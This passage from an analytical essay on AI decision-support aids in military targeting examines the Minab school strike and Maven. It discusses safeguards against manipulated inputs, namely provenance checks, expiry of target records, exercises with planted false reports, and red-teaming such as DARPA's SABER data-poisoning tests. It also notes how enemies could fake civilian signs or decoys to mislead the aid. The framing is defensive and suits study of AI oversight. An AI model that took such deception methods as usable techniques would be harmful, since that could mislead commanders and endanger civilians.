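However, the detector missed three-quarters of the lies. Messages it did not flag were only slightly less likely to be lies than messages overall, as 61 of those 980 (6 per cent) were lies, compared with 8 per cent of all messages. Most of the lies it missed contained no explicit proposal. On a second collection of games, about 73 per cent of its flags were correct. Wongkamjan and colleagues have yet to test whether warnings help people during a live game. The method also needs a program that can evaluate every position.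 Cicero does this for Diplomacy, but no program does it as well for war.

### Showing source and age

An aid can attach provenance to each claim, recording where the information came from, when it was observed and who has handled it since. Staff can then see that a "new" report relies on a photograph from 2019, or that ten articles share one publisher.

People are more likely to catch an AI's mistakes when checking and correcting them takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones if a correction required extra work. Commanders should therefore be able to open the original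 photograph with one click, and to mark a target as doubtful as quickly as they can approve it.

People can ignore a warning that information is old, so an expiry date would be stronger. A target entry would lose its clearance after a set time until somebody compared a new image with the old ones. In the earlier example, ten years without checks left about 49 civilian sites on a list of 1,000 targets. Reliable yearly checks would keep the number at five or fewer. At half an hour per entry, the checks would take 500 hours a year, a small effort compared with the harm of one wrong strike.

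Provenance checks work very well against stale information and fairly well against recycled images and planted web pages. They are nearly useless against decoys, because a photograph of inflatable tanks can be an hour old, come from the brigade's own drone, and still mislead the commander.

### Arguing the opposing case

A commander can assign a person or software to argue that the aid is wrong. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They say its purpose is to improve analysts' conclusions by evaluating and challenging them.

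Showing people arguments for and against a claim helps them judge it, but perhaps no more than showing them the evidence would. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024, summarised by the University of Maryland), Si, Goyal and colleagues had people check factual claims. People worked much faster with a language model's explanations than with a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but the explanations misled them badly when the model was wrong. Giving them arguments for and against each claim reduced that problem, but worked no better than showing them the retrieved documents.

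People also discount a critic who is only playing a role. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, a group member who really disagreed prompted better thinking than an assigned devil's advocate. Institutions can ignore their critics too. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to challenge its own assessments, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023.

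Assigning a critic takes one or two officers' time and causes some irritation. It can help against manipulation because the critic can ask who benefits if the staff believe the report, a question often missing from both human and language-model analysis. But Heuer warned that deception can explain anything, so the critic should have to name an observation that would settle the matter before the deadline, such as whether the tanks are warm at dawn, and have the authority to order it.

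### Exercises with secretly corrupted inputs

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A headquarters could do the same in exercises. Controllers would plant false reports in a copy of the aid's data, without telling the staff when or how, and count how many the staff catch.

Experiencing an aid's failures seems to make people check its advice more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced occasional failures of the aid in training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though still not always enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, which is a reason to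 include failures from the first week of training.

This evidence concerns faults, and no published trial has tested a headquarters against planned deception. Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If staff caught six out of ten planted deceptions, their true catch rate could be between about 26 and 88 per cent. If they caught 60 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 50 to 70 per cent.

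Controllers who plant false reports in an exercise must also count how many true reports the staff reject, or the exercise will reward disbelieving everything. They need to keep the false reports out of the real database. Of the practices here, this exercise trains people most directly to deal with manipulation, but it covers only the tricks the controllers think of.

### Attacking the aid before the enemy does

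Exercises test the staff, while adversarial testing looks for weaknesses in the aid itself. A red team plays the enemy and tries to make the aid fail. The defeats of the Go program KataGo show why testing against ordinary opponents isn't enough.

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme has a 24-month plan to build a red team that attacks military systems in realistic settings (*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under conditions they controlled.

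Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, says testers have concentrated too much on the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places to attack, including the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links. After four months of planning, the red team is to spend nine months on driverless ground vehicles, then repeat the process with drones. According to DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the attackers must deal with several sensors at once, such as cameras and laser scanners, and will get different amounts of information about their target, which should show how much secrecy protects a system.

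DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). No results are public yet, and even good ones would apply only partly to AI aids for commanders, because SABER involves attacking autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Software that reads reports and ranks targets has more inputs that an enemy could corrupt, and the person using it may or may not notice the corruption.

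Testing also has to continue after the aid enters service, because suppliers change the software and enemies change their methods. Maven's switch to new language models in 2026 would have made many earlier test results obsolete. Staff can do some of the testing themselves by checking a random sample of recommendations against separate sources. If they check 60 and find none wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the aid's error rate is below 5 per cent. The sample must be random, because a deception may work best in the cases where the aid is most confident. These checks cannot detect a deception that an enemy is saving for the day of the attack.

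### Authority to slow or switch off the aid

If the checks go badly, somebody must be able to stop using the aid. For example, a headquarters could pause the aid when at least three of 20 random checks find an error. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, this rule will cause a false alarm about 8 per cent of the time. If manipulation has raised the error rate to 30 per cent, the rule will trigger a pause about 96 per cent of the time. Setting the threshold in advance also protects junior officers from having to argue for a pause in the middle of an operation.

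Even an aid that is often wrong can be better than none. The figures from the food experiment suggest that its users would have been better off without the AI only if it had been wrong more than about 55 per cent of the time. But that estimate counts every error equally, and an enemy will try to cause the few errors that matter most, so a commander may be right to stop using an aid at a much lower error rate.

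The authority to stop using an AI aid is of little use if nobody can work without it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that repeated reliance on AI may erode officers' ability to make complex assessments themselves. Units would need to practise planning without the aid, which leaves less time for other training.

Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, calls for stronger safeguards, noting that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have been useful after Minab, when the campaign still had more than a month to run. But an enemy who knew the rule could try to take the aid out of the war with little effort by staging an atrocity. Pausing the aid only for the affected type of target or source of data would reduce that incentive and be easier for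 commanders to accept.

### What CSET recommends

Most of these practices need an institution behind them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes five recommendations for armed forces that use AI aids:

- Commanders should decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use an aid.
- Operators should have thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations should have to pass an exam.
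- Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance data with technical experts.
- Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI, similar to a safety officer.
- That officer should record the aid's flaws and the users' mistakes, as the services already do for accidents.

These recommendations are sensible, but CSET bases them on existing military safety practice, not on a trial of the whole package. West Point cadets did resist wrong AI advice better than civilians, though it is not known whether training was the reason. The recommendations also mainly guard against ordinary error and misuse. Accident reporting depends on someone noticing the accident, but a deception that works may go unnoticed and be recorded as a success.

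The number of users is also a problem. One day of training and examination for each of Maven's 100,000 or more users would take about 450 working years. CSET's plan to reserve exams for people involved in lethal operations is therefore wise, provided that it includes the analysts who maintain the target records, because the error at Minab probably began with them.

### What changed after Minab

Central Command has reportedly adopted some of these remedies. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), from The Yeshiva World, is the fullest account available, but it is second-hand and draws on reporting by Bloomberg. It says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added open-source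 information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

These changes address what went wrong fairly well, since public images and business listings would have identified the school. But Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the official intelligence databases. Unless someone else corrects them, the wrong label will reappear the next time someone uses the databases. More flags will also not help if senior commanders ignore them.

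The remedy also gives AI more to do, although relying on it too much may have been part of the problem. According to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of another Bloomberg report, Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The remedy is compatible with this criticism because it uses software to question targets rather than produce them. Still, if Maven finds no inconsistencies, an officer may see no reason to look for them.

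The changes could even give a deceptive enemy a new weakness to exploit. An enemy who knows that Maven searches public sources for signs of civilian life can fake them, for example by listing a missile store online as a clinic. This is a reason to confirm such signs with a sensor, but not to ignore them, because wrongly sparing a missile store is usually a much smaller error than bombing a clinic.

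It is hard to say more while the investigation remains secret. In a letter, Democratic U.S. senators asked for the complete findings and an unclassified version by 20 July. Kaine asked separately what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. His question is central to the failure, since an analyst noticed the school in 2019.

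In 2022, the Pentagon began a programme to prevent such strikes, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. Nobody can test that claim, but mapping civilians provides the kind of separate information that the Minab target record lacked.

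### Do the rules cover AI aids?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in lethal force, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out AI aids, which analyse intelligence, recommend targets and rank plans. In their view, officials have neglected these systems because a human makes the final decision, even though the software shapes that decision before it reaches the human.

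They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that it has to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target, have people review every such target at every stage, keep readable logs and carry out legal reviews of the aids. Reviewing every target would be demanding. At ten minutes a target, reviews at three separate stages would have taken about 170 hours for each day of the Iran campaign.

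Existing law applies whatever software the staff use. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch notes that the attacker must otherwise cancel or suspend the strike. A commander cannot escape these duties by saying that Maven recommended the target. Lawyers have readily applied these rules to the Minab strike. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) analysed it under targeting law within a month, and in November *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the evidence for a violation. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

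That reply is right about who is responsible, but it does not say what a headquarters must do beforehand. The law requires "feasible" verification without specifying how often to test an aid, when a target record expires or who may switch the software off. US doctrine left target vetting optional, and the general duty to verify was not enough at Minab. A directive could, without new principles, turn that duty into specific steps that an inspector can check before anyone is killed.

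The rules have changed somewhat in 2026, though mostly in ways that don't concern the reliability of judgement. In March the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record, which Hudson says is meant to secure its funding. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing until that standard is finished, because armed forces are already using the aids in war.
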